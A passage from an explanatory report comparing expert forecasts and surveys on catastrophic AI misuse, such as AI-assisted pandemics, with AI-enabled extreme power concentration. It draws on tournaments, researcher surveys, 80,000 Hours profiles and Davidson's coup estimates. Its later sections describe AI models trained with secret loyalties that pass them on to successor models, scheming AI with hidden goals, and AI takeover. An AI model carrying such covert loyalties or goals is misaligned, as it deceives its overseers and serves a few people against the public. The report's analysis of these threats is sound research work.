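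The groups were much closer on a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. A dictatorship caused by AI could meet the well-being condition if it made most people miserable, but not if it kept them comfortable, and it might not if it frightened them into claiming to be happy. FRI asked for a single probability for the whole set, so readers cannot tell how much of the 30% or 40% came from dictatorships.

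### Why FRI left out dictatorship

FRI had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. In an online discussion of the results, its staff said that, after interviews with experts, they had struggled to find satisfying resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and had found it even harder for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The concerned experts who advised them thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

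A trillion dollars and a million people are clear thresholds, but to ask about dystopia, FRI would have had to decide how many people must be unfree, in what respects, and what would make their condition permanent. Forecasters who filled in those details differently would have been answering different questions. Nobody would be able to check a forecast of dystopia, but nobody can check a million-year collapse either, so that cannot have been the only difficulty. Leaving dystopia out made the answers more comparable, but they don't cover one of the outcomes that people fear.

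One reader objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. He argued that AI systems could seize control of the world and kill hundreds of millions of people while the economy grew rapidly and far more than a million people survived. They could also gain power peacefully, through trade and legal rights, and kill nobody. Neither case would meet the definition, although humanity would have lost control of its future in both. He added that a totalitarian lock-in would probably not cause an economic collapse or leave a tiny population either.

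FRI's staff replied that they had checked their findings against another outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave this 32% and the median sceptic 1%, so the groups remained far apart under a different definition. The staff also thought that extinction and collapse captured much of the risk as the concerned participants saw it. But they agreed that they needed a better way to define a takeover, asked for suggestions and promised to consider them in future projects.

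The reply addresses the worry that the gap between the groups depended on the definition. It is less useful for dictatorship, because the 60% threshold also counts deaths. FRI's staff then discussed an improvement, measuring how far AI systems control resources and power. But if a president or a company's executives used AI systems they controlled to rule everyone else, a question about control by AI would still not count this. A reader of the 2022 results had asked for a more relevant forecast, of how likely AI is to give dictatorial powers to a few people or strengthen existing dictators. FRI's 2026 panel did consider authoritarian backsliding.

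Because of this omission, neither project can show whether misuse or power concentration is the greater danger. A sceptic could believe that AI has a 10% chance of producing a permanent world dictatorship this century and still answer 0.12%, as long as the regime left enough people alive and the economy working. A reader who sees 3% for engineered pathogens and no figure for dictatorship might conclude that experts worry more about pathogens, but FRI never asked them to compare the two.

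The 2022 tournament would still have counted an AI catastrophe if a government had used AI to seize power and killed a tenth of humanity in the process. It would not have counted a bloodless coup that led to the same regime, so a count based on deaths understates the risk of AI-enabled power concentration relative to misuse.

### Language models and epidemics

In FRI's next forecasts of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked directly whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, raise the risk of an epidemic. They had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The 2022 tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths, 8,000 times as high.

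The Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study describes a more specialised panel than the one in 2022. The new panel included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of the 46 experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants first gave a baseline probability, then revised it under assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place. The experts' medians were as follows.

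| Assumption | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row includes two safeguards. In the first, AI companies keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In the second, the major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. Together, these safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the increase that the experts had attributed to AI. The forecasts don't cover how private weights might affect power concentration.

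The 1.5% estimate assumes that AI reached the virologists' level in early 2026, which most participants did not expect until after 2030. A forecaster who gives the epidemic a 0.3% baseline chance and a 1.5% chance under this condition can give the condition a probability of at most 20%. This is because the baseline must be at least as high as the chance that AI reaches this level and the epidemic then happens, and 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%.

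By April 2025, FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had given the test to OpenAI's model o3, and it matched the top team of virologists. If the experts stood by their conditional forecasts, their estimate for 2028 should now be closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But they might revise it by less than they had said they would, because after learning that a model has passed the test, they may decide that the test was easier than it looked.

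Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers this time, whereas in 2022 their estimates for a pathogen catastrophe had differed by a factor of almost four. The new question was about a single year in the near future and a much smaller disaster, and FRI had recruited more widely among biologists. Because these things changed at once, the study can't show which of them brought the two groups' answers closer.

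Even when groups within one study agree, estimates can differ between studies. In 2022, superforecasters expected about 0.19 biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, which is roughly 0.7% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is more than double the 2025 baseline of 0.3%. The 2025 baseline also covers epidemics that start by accident, if "human-caused" means what it did in FRI's next survey.

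The increase over the baseline is more informative about catastrophic misuse than the baseline itself. The experts attributed 1.2 percentage points of annual risk to AI that can troubleshoot like a top team of virologists. Some of those additional epidemics might be accidents in which an amateur is infected while following a model's instructions. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would also be far smaller than most of the catastrophes in other estimates of misuse.

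### A forecast revised after a laboratory trial

A 2025 trial let FRI see how forecasters would react to new evidence. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results.

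The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, not a statistically significant difference. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Forecasters in this study overestimated how much models would help people with laboratory work, whereas those in the previous study had underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written test.

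Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered both accidental and deliberate releases. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the experts' baseline in the earlier study, even though o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

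Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results of the trial and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of the outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps because participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

The forecasters allowed that AI could make a difference. Their median estimate for 2028 would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with newer LLMs and only 5% without them. If half of the novices succeeded with LLMs, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.5% in the earlier study. They considered such results unlikely and expected only 7% of novices to succeed with LLMs in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

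## How AI researchers rated the two dangers, 2023 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities but did not ask about dictatorship until 2026. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has asked AI researchers about misuse and authoritarian control in the same list of questions, but the researchers rated how much concern each deserved, not how likely it was.

### The 2023 ratings

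AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, after earlier ones in 2016 and 2022. It invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied. About half of them (1,345) rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, choosing from "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" and "extreme concern". Three of the scenarios, as worded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, come closest to catastrophic misuse and extreme power concentration.

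| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | A little or no concern |
|---|---|---|
| "AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)" | 73% | 27% |
| "Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population" | 73% | 27% |
| "AI systems worsen economic inequality by disproportionally benefiting certain individuals" | 71% | 29% |

In the text, Grace and colleagues give only the combined share for the two higher grades. They show all four grades separately in a bar chart without percentages, although anyone can calculate the exact shares from the public, anonymised answers. They sorted the scenarios in the chart from most to least extreme concern, with authoritarian rulers third, inequality fourth and dangerous groups fifth. They presumably sorted by the share who chose "extreme", because sorting by the combined share would have put inequality below dangerous groups.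 If so, slightly more people were extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers than about dangerous groups.

The gap of two percentage points between inequality and the other scenarios amounts to about 27 of the 1,345 respondents. In a sample that size, chance alone could move each figure by about 2.4 points in either direction, so the combined shares don't show which scenario worries AI researchers most.

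The 73% of respondents with substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups may not be the same people as the 73% with that level of concern about authoritarian rulers. At least 46% must have had it about both, because the two shares add up to 46 points more than 100%. Up to 27% could have had it only about dangerous groups, and up to another 27% only about authoritarian rulers.

### How well the scenarios fit the two dangers

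The scenario about dangerous groups has no severity threshold, so a virus that killed a hundred people would fit it as well as one that killed a hundred million. It is also unclear whether a hostile government counts as a dangerous group.

The scenario about authoritarian rulers is further from extreme power concentration. It describes existing rulers using AI to control their populations, which a respondent could reasonably think is already happening. It doesn't mention a coup in a democracy, a company that becomes more powerful than the state, or lock-in. Economic inequality could also get much worse without giving anyone unchecked power.

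Two other scenarios on the list describe possible steps toward extreme power concentration. Of the respondents, 79% had substantial or extreme concern about AI systems manipulating large-scale trends in public opinion, and 47% had that much concern about a scenario in which "near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless". Researchers could therefore appear to worry more about power concentration than about misuse, or much less, depending on which scenario is used to represent power concentration.

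Economic powerlessness is a far worse outcome than inequality, yet it drew 24 points less concern, probably because respondents thought it less likely. Grace and colleagues similarly suggest that polls about AI and jobs get different results because some describe more extreme outcomes than others. If perceived likelihood affects concern this much, a scenario where a few people seize control of the world might have scored well below 73%, even among respondents who considered it the worst outcome on the list.

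### A concern rating is not a probability

The 73% is a share of respondents, not the probability of a scenario. Because the question asked how much concern a scenario *deserves*, a rating can reflect more than likelihood and severity. Some respondents may have lowered their rating for a danger they thought already got enough attention.

Suppose two people rate the scenario about dangerous groups:

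| Respondent | Chance that it happens within thirty years | Deaths if it happens | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 200 | Substantial concern |
| B | 1% | 100 million | Substantial concern |

A is worried because an attack seems almost certain, and B is worried because an attack would be a catastrophe. If a forecaster asked them for the chance of an attack that kills more than a million people, A would say almost zero and B would say 1%. A third person might share B's estimates but choose "a little concern" because they think governments already spend enough on preventing pandemics.

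A four-grade scale also gives respondents little room to compare dangers. Someone who thinks an AI-enabled dictatorship is a hundred times as likely as an AI-enabled pandemic can choose "extreme concern" for both. Respondents have to choose among dangers when they are asked for their top three concerns, as they were in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One group of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause this, and their mean answer was 16.2%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it, and their mean answer was 19.4%. Only the first question covers misuse, but the difference between the means can't be used to estimate the risk from misuse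 and other causes besides loss of control, because it is minus 3.2 percentage points.

The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, but with 1,321 and 661 answers, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. In any case, "disempowerment of the human species" is an awkward description of a world in which a few humans have all the power, so the result of this subtraction would be a poor measure of the risk of dictatorship.

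### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey included the three scenarios again, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The article gives a single range for all three, with between 69% and 72% of respondents reporting substantial or extreme concern.

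Concern about dangerous groups and concern about authoritarian rulers had therefore each fallen by one to four points and were still within three points of each other. Concern about inequality had fallen by up to two points or risen by up to one. If about half of the respondents rated the scenarios, as in 2023, chance alone could produce a change of up to about four points. Portfolio's range does not show which of the three concerns now ranked highest.

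Other concerns on the list also fell slightly. The share of respondents with substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83% for false information, which had the highest share in both surveys, and from 79% to 77% for manipulation of public opinion.

Over the same period, researchers' median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median probably exaggerates the change, because people like round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%. Researchers also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous survey. So researchers can become more pessimistic about extinction, and expect powerful AI sooner, without becoming more concerned about dangerous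 groups or authoritarian rulers.

The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents gave them before o3 matched the top virologists, so the ratings cannot reflect researchers' reactions to that result.

### Who replied

The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the fourth survey. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who reply have the same opinions as those who don't, but the results depend heavily on that assumption. If we assume nothing about the 85% who did not reply in 2023, the share of invited researchers with substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups could be anywhere from 11% to 96%.

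The usual objection to the 2023 survey is that people who fear AI are more likely to take part, which would inflate the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is one of the articles that criticize the survey. Grace answers the objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation so that people without strong views would also have a reason to reply. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering a question, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Those who rated the scenarios did so before the survey mentioned extinction.

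Grace concedes that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to reply. She argues that they are too few to affect the results much, since only 10.3% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

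That is a good defence of the 5%, but it doesn't cover the concern ratings. A small group with lopsided views can also change how two scenarios compare. Suppose 10% of respondents were AI safety enthusiasts, and all of them had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups but only half had it about authoritarian rulers. Without them, the share with that level of concern about dangerous groups would fall from 73% to 70%, and the share for authoritarian rulers would rise to about 76%. This example is extreme, because a fair sample would still include some of these people, but it shows how easily the tie could break.

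AI Impacts also checked which groups replied less often. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average invited researcher, people with more than 1,000 citations 69%, and people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia 84%. Seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of how likely extremely bad outcomes were. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so having more of them in the sample would have raised that figure. Views on authoritarian rulers may vary between countries more than views on engineered viruses do, so an uneven sample could distort the rating for authoritarian rulers without affecting the one for engineered viruses.

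Grace's checks use data from 2023, when the response rate was 1.5 times that of the fourth survey. AI Impacts also removed 472 of the fourth survey's 2,052 respondents (23%) because it had invited them by mistake. That is a legitimate reason, though Grace had criticised a rival survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, partly for apparently excluding 20% of completed answers. The rival survey had a response rate of 4%.

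According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. These researchers may know more than others about what the newest models can do, but they also have a financial interest in the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this kind may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

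Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would be answering questions outside their field. Whether a terrorist group can grow a virus depends partly on laboratory skill, and whether a ruler can control a population depends partly on the loyalty of the police and the army. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI development. Specialists in those fields would not necessarily do better, though, since the virologists forecast the laboratory trial poorly.

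## Problem profiles and probabilities given by individual researchers

AI researchers who answer a general survey are mostly judging dangers outside their field. Since 2025, a handful of people have worked directly on AI-enabled power concentration. They explain in far more detail how it could happen, but seldom estimate its probability.

### The profile of extreme power concentration

80,000 Hours writes "problem profiles" to help readers choose a problem to work on. In April 2025 it published *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile about deliberate seizures of power. Later that year it replaced this with *Extreme power concentration*, a much longer profile by Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the Oxford AI strategy centre Forethought. It also covers slower ways that power could become concentrated.

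Researchers disagree about how small a ruling group must be for power to count as extremely concentrated. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her work, that some worry mainly about rule by one person or a few, while others also worry about rule by hundreds or thousands. Including the larger groups can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged, so two people who expect the same future could give different estimates.

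In its profile, 80,000 Hours describes a power grab as one route to power concentration, for example by an official whose military AI obeys him personally or an attacker who hacks many weapons at once. It also considers a more speculative case, in which somebody controls so much more AI labour than everyone else that they can outwit a whole country or quickly build a secret army.

Economic forces could also concentrate power without anyone seizing it. Hadshar discusses how governments could come to depend on AI companies for revenue, and how one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world. One that started with 60% of world output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would have 99% of world output after about 18 years. Hadshar lists several obstacles to this. The leader would have to start with more than half of the world economy, give up gains from trade and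 stop its technology from spreading.

The third route, which Hadshar calls "epistemic interference", is the loss of people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, even if nobody intended it. Companies might hide what their best systems can do, or events might move too fast for anyone without such systems to follow. She considers this the least-studied route and doubts that it would be enough on its own, but it would make the others harder to stop.

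A fictional scenario in the profile combines all three. A company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a council that directs all AI development in the United States. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, economic models running on Apex's own systems predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control of the council but have no need to, so a forecast of coups would not count this outcome.

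Hadshar gives no probability of extreme power concentration in the text or notes. 80,000 Hours calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning" but also says the outcome is "far from guaranteed". The profile's phrase "decently likely" describes some of the mechanisms, such as AI replacing human workers and feedback loops that give one developer a large lead. The forecasts in the notes also concern other events. For example, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

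Likely mechanisms can still lead to an unlikely outcome. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI replaces most workers, a 50% chance that one developer then gains a large lead, and a 20% chance that existing institutions then fail to restrain it. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%. The chance of extreme power concentration by any route would be higher, but "decently likely" is too vague to calculate it from.

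Hadshar's concern also depends on further progress in AI. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would worry about moderate power concentration but not much about the extreme kind. She is alarmed by the prospect of AI that can do most or all human work.

### What the ranks measure

80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its top rating, "highest priority". In January 2026 it ranked the problem second among the world's most pressing problems, behind AI systems that seek power for themselves and ahead of engineered pandemics, according to Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026). 80,000 Hours also has a profile on catastrophic AI misuse, published by June 2025, which it lists among its "emerging priorities", below its core problems.

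It would be a mistake to read this as a forecast that power concentration is more likely than misuse. As 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* explains, the ranking is meant to show where an additional person can do the most good. It depends on three things:

- **Scale** is the amount of harm at stake, which depends on how likely the problem is and how bad it would be.
- **Neglectedness** is high when few people or little money are going into the problem.
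- **Solvability** is how much progress additional work would make. An older description of the method by 80,000 Hours defines it as the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources.

An unlikely problem can therefore rank above a likely one. In this invented example, the two catastrophes are equally bad:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 4% | 1% |
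| People already working on it | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of the risk that doubling the workforce would remove | 10% | 10% |
| Risk that one more person would remove, in percentage points | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

Problem A is four times as likely, but an additional person does 25 times as much good on problem B, because that person increases its workforce by 1%, compared with 0.01% for problem A.

The real difference in neglectedness may be even larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that work to prevent engineered pandemics receives $1 billion to $2 billion a year. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration at a handful of organisations, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. These amounts aren't fully comparable because she also mentions private funding. Still, a gap of this size could lead 80,000 Hours to rank power concentration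 above pandemics even if it thought a pandemic was much more likely.

Solvability is harder to judge because, according to 80,000 Hours, so few people have tried to prevent power concentration that nobody yet knows what works. Although the organization rates the problem "highest priority", it advises most readers to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because badly planned efforts could make things worse.

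The list also divides misuse differently from most surveys. Its entry on engineered pandemics includes those in which AI plays no part, while its profile on catastrophic AI misuse also covers other new weapons. A single entry for all misuse might rank higher than either. The list took its present form in June 2025, when 80,000 Hours merged several categories into one ranking and widened its coverage of AI, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). In April, 80,000 Hours had decided to focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can.

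Values affect the order too. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, so it considers a permanent dictatorship much worse than one that lasts twenty years. It expects that someone who cared only about people alive today would probably still put AI and biological risks at the top, but might well order them differently. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its own order is wrong in some ways.

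### Clare's estimate for permanent totalitarianism

80,000 Hours has published a numerical estimate for a narrower danger, stable totalitarianism, in which a totalitarian regime lasts for many millennia or forever. Stephen Clare wrote its profile of the problem, and in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) he called it a serious risk.

Clare divides the danger into three steps. A totalitarian regime has to exist, dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. He expects such regimes to exist for decades at least. A regime could gain dominance by conquest, or by taking over a great power or a future world government. To entrench itself, it would then have to defeat every rival, suppress resistance at home and solve the problem of succession.

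In 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a "highly simplified calculation" puts the chance of this below 1% over roughly the next century. One of its inputs is a 5% chance that a dictator succeeds, assuming that AI makes permanent rule possible and that the dictator tries. With that input, the total stays below 1% as long as the chance of such an attempt is below 20%:

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus attributes a much lower estimate to Clare, about a 1 in 30,000 chance of permanent totalitarian rule over the whole world. That is compatible with "below 1%", but it is 300 times lower than 1%. If the 5% stays the same, the lower estimate implies only about a 1 in 1,500 chance that anyone makes an attempt. 80,000 Hours revised the profile in response to feedback after publishing it, so the two figures may come from different versions.

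Althaus called his probability "considerably higher" than Clare's, but said he hadn't thought much about it. His estimate covers a broader event, because he counts a regime that controls any non-trivial fraction of humanity's future. He also suspected that he and Clare disagreed about how strongly other countries would resist.

Clare's estimate depends heavily on expected resistance. The risk seems low partly because a permanent tyranny would be so awful that people would make a big effort to stop it. The risk would be higher if people did nothing because the estimate was low.

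80,000 Hours rates stable totalitarianism only "sometimes recommended", mainly because it seems less likely than other catastrophes. Hadshar's profile gives no probability for extreme power concentration, and Clare's estimate for stable totalitarianism cannot be used in its place. Extreme power concentration that ended after fifty years, or that left people comfortable and largely unmolested, would not be stable totalitarianism. The probability of extreme power concentration could therefore be many times higher than Clare's estimate.

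### Davidson's estimates for the United States

Power grabs have received the most detailed treatment of the three routes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, identify three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- **Singular loyalties.** Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them personally. Tom Davidson thinks a president might argue that a robot army should naturally follow its commander-in-chief, and he isn't sure that existing law would forbid it.
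- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody at an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model then helps to build later models, it can pass the loyalty on to them, including those that the army uses.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much more capable than anyone else's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson imagined an executive who secretly diverts 1% of a company's computing power and gets the equivalent of a million brilliant people planning a power grab.

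In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), released on 17 July, Gus Docker asked Davidson about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next thirty years. Davidson guessed "10% or something" for the United States, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which republished the interview. He would have said around 2% based on existing political trends, ignoring AI. On these figures, AI accounts for about four-fifths of the risk.

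Davidson based the 10% on his expectation that AI will improve quickly while very little restrains the people who control it. He saw no interest in the United States in regulating AI companies, and he thought the president was successfully using legal strategies to expand his own power. When Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson called it a tough question and gave no number. He said he could not rule out a coup, because AI might automate AI research within three years and become superintelligent a year later.

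A 10% risk over thirty years would be about 1.7% over five if it were the same every year, but Davidson expects the danger to rise when AI can replace soldiers and officials. He thinks the outcome may then become clear within one four-year presidential term. If society has by then deployed AI systems that keep power balanced, the risk could almost disappear. On that view, most of the 10% falls within a few years, though nobody knows which ones.

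Davidson repeated the number in August 2025, in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). When Daniel Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson answered 10% but called the number "very made up". This time neither of them mentioned a time horizon. Davidson added that he gave roughly the same probability to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves.

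He also sketched how he would get to 10%. Some conditions seemed fairly likely to him: a very small number of companies develop superintelligent AI, few checks restrain their chief executives, and those executives want somewhat more power. Two further steps seemed less likely. Somebody would have to decide to do something as egregious as building in secret loyalties, and the plan would have to work. He suggested 40% for each:

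0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The likelier conditions would together need a probability of about 60% to bring 16% down to 10%. But Davidson noticed as he spoke that a coup could come from either a company or a head of state, and that perhaps he should add the two probabilities. If each route had a 10% chance, the total would be close to 20%. The calculation represents his thinking only roughly, and he didn't revise his answer.

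The 10% estimate covers only the United States. Davidson thinks autocratic rulers, such as those in China and Russia, are more likely to use AI to complete their control because they start with so much power. If so, the chance of at least one such case somewhere in the world must be above 10%. The chance that a small group ends up ruling the whole world could still be lower, because a dictator of the United States would also have to dominate other countries, though Davidson thinks one with a large lead in AI might be able to.

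The table collects these estimates.

| Estimate and source | Event | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, July 2025: about 10% (The Cognitive Revolution) | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | None |
| Davidson, July 2025: about 2% (The Cognitive Revolution) | The same kind of loss of democracy, from existing political trends | 30 years | Ignoring AI |
| Davidson, August 2025: 10% (AXRP) | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None | None |
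| Davidson, August 2025: roughly 10% (AXRP) | AI takeover | None | None |
| Clare: below 1% (80,000 Hours) | Stable totalitarianism | About a century | None |
| Clare: 5% (80,000 Hours) | A dictator makes totalitarian rule permanent | About a century | It is possible and the dictator tries |
| Clare: about 1 in 30,000 (Althaus) | A totalitarian regime controls the world indefinitely | Not stated | None |

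Clare and Davidson do not necessarily disagree, even though Davidson's estimate is more than ten times Clare's. A coup in the United States could fail to spread, or collapse when the dictator died, and Clare would count neither outcome as stable totalitarianism. If all stable totalitarianism began with an American coup, a 10% chance of a coup and a 1% chance of stable totalitarianism would mean that one coup in ten led to it.

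None of these estimates covers catastrophic misuse. Davidson compared his coup estimate with the risk of AI takeover, and a commenter from Coefficient Giving on *New 80k problem profile* thought the risk from power concentration was at least as great as the risk from AI takeover. Neither comparison shows whether power concentration is more likely than an AI-assisted pandemic, so readers have to rely on the arguments to compare those two risks.

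### The case that misuse is the greater danger

Davidson, Clare and Hadshar all make concessions that support this view. The kind of coup Davidson describes needs very advanced AI. Secret loyalties become a serious danger only when AI does most AI research, and many of his scenarios also require machines that can replace soldiers. An AI system that helps with laboratory work could be enough for terrorists, even if it couldn't command an army.

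Someone plotting a coup would also face more obstacles than someone trying to start a pandemic, and any one of them could stop the coup. Davidson told AXRP that a future army would run on hundreds of different AI systems, and that a company would have to design them all to ultimately obey it. Contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. The company's leader would also need to be confident that the AI was not secretly pursuing goals of its own.

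Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful today. Hadshar regards this as the strongest objection to her view. Rival companies, courts, generals and voters all have reasons to resist, whereas a terrorist group with a pathogen needs nobody's consent. The number of possible attackers matters as well. If AI made 1,000 groups capable of starting a pandemic, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be:

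1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Only a few people will ever be in a position to take over a country with AI. Catastrophic misuse could therefore be more likely than a takeover, unless one of those people is very likely to try and to succeed.

The harm might be smaller too. The profile acknowledges that AI could make people without political power rich, if their rulers allowed it. A ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents, and some of those who end up with power might want to improve the world. One commenter on Hadshar's post found a related argument decisive: people's selfish wants are soon satisfied, so rulers with the resources of whole galaxies would spend most of them on others. 80,000 Hours does not find the more modest versions of this argument very convincing, because people willing to seize power often have other bad traits, and secure rulers lose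 any incentive to keep their promises.

Hadshar answers the objection about resistance by arguing that people may fail to coordinate even when they share an interest. Courts and elections developed at human speed, and AI might move faster. War or mass unemployment could distract the public. Large returns on investment could buy off members of the elite. Elections could continue while a few oligarchs chose the candidates and made the important decisions, in which case there might be no single moment when everyone could see that they had to resist.

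### The case that power concentration is the greater danger

Few people want to kill millions of strangers, but many want more power. Davidson expects company leaders to use AI to increase their influence a little at a time, and said Elon Musk was already altering the instructions of the chatbot Grok to make it promote political views he likes. A leader can gain a lot of influence this way without ever deciding to stage a coup, whereas a terrorist has to choose mass murder from the start.

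Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. Hadshar cites a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by ten soldiers and a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) carried out by sixty. Such small groups succeed when they can persuade or frighten everyone else into not intervening.

The record of past coups is weaker evidence of this risk than it first appears, because mature democracies have almost never had them. Davidson and Hadshar reply that AI could remove what has protected these democracies. Every ruler today depends on other people's cooperation, but one who could replace soldiers, officials and workers with obedient AI systems might no longer need it. The rarity of past coups in rich democracies may therefore be a poor guide to the risk once such systems exist.

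Davidson also compares secret loyalties with scheming, in which an AI system acquires hidden goals that its developers never intended. He argues that secret loyalties are more technically plausible, because someone would be deliberately trying to create and conceal them. Readers who already take AI takeover seriously can therefore consistently give power grabs a low probability only if they expect few people to attempt them or believe that other safeguards would stop them.

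Filan questioned this comparison, saying that an executive who believes AI might turn on its makers should hesitate to put it in charge of an army, even if it seems loyal to him. Davidson agreed that such fears would help, but he worries that companies won't be fearful enough and will deploy AI throughout the economy and government before anyone can be sure whom it serves.

Finally, lock-in could make the harm from extreme power concentration last much longer than the harm from a pandemic. Clare considers permanent totalitarianism as bad as extinction, possibly worse. Someone who shares that judgement could consider power concentration the greater danger even if it is much less likely than a pandemic.

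Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, compared the two dangers more directly than Davidson did. He takes the risks of openly available AI models very seriously, but the interview convinced him that power concentration deserves as much attention or more, partly because people still have time to set norms and safeguards. That reason supports working on power concentration now even if a coup is no more likely than catastrophic misuse.

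### Whether concentrated power would reduce other risks

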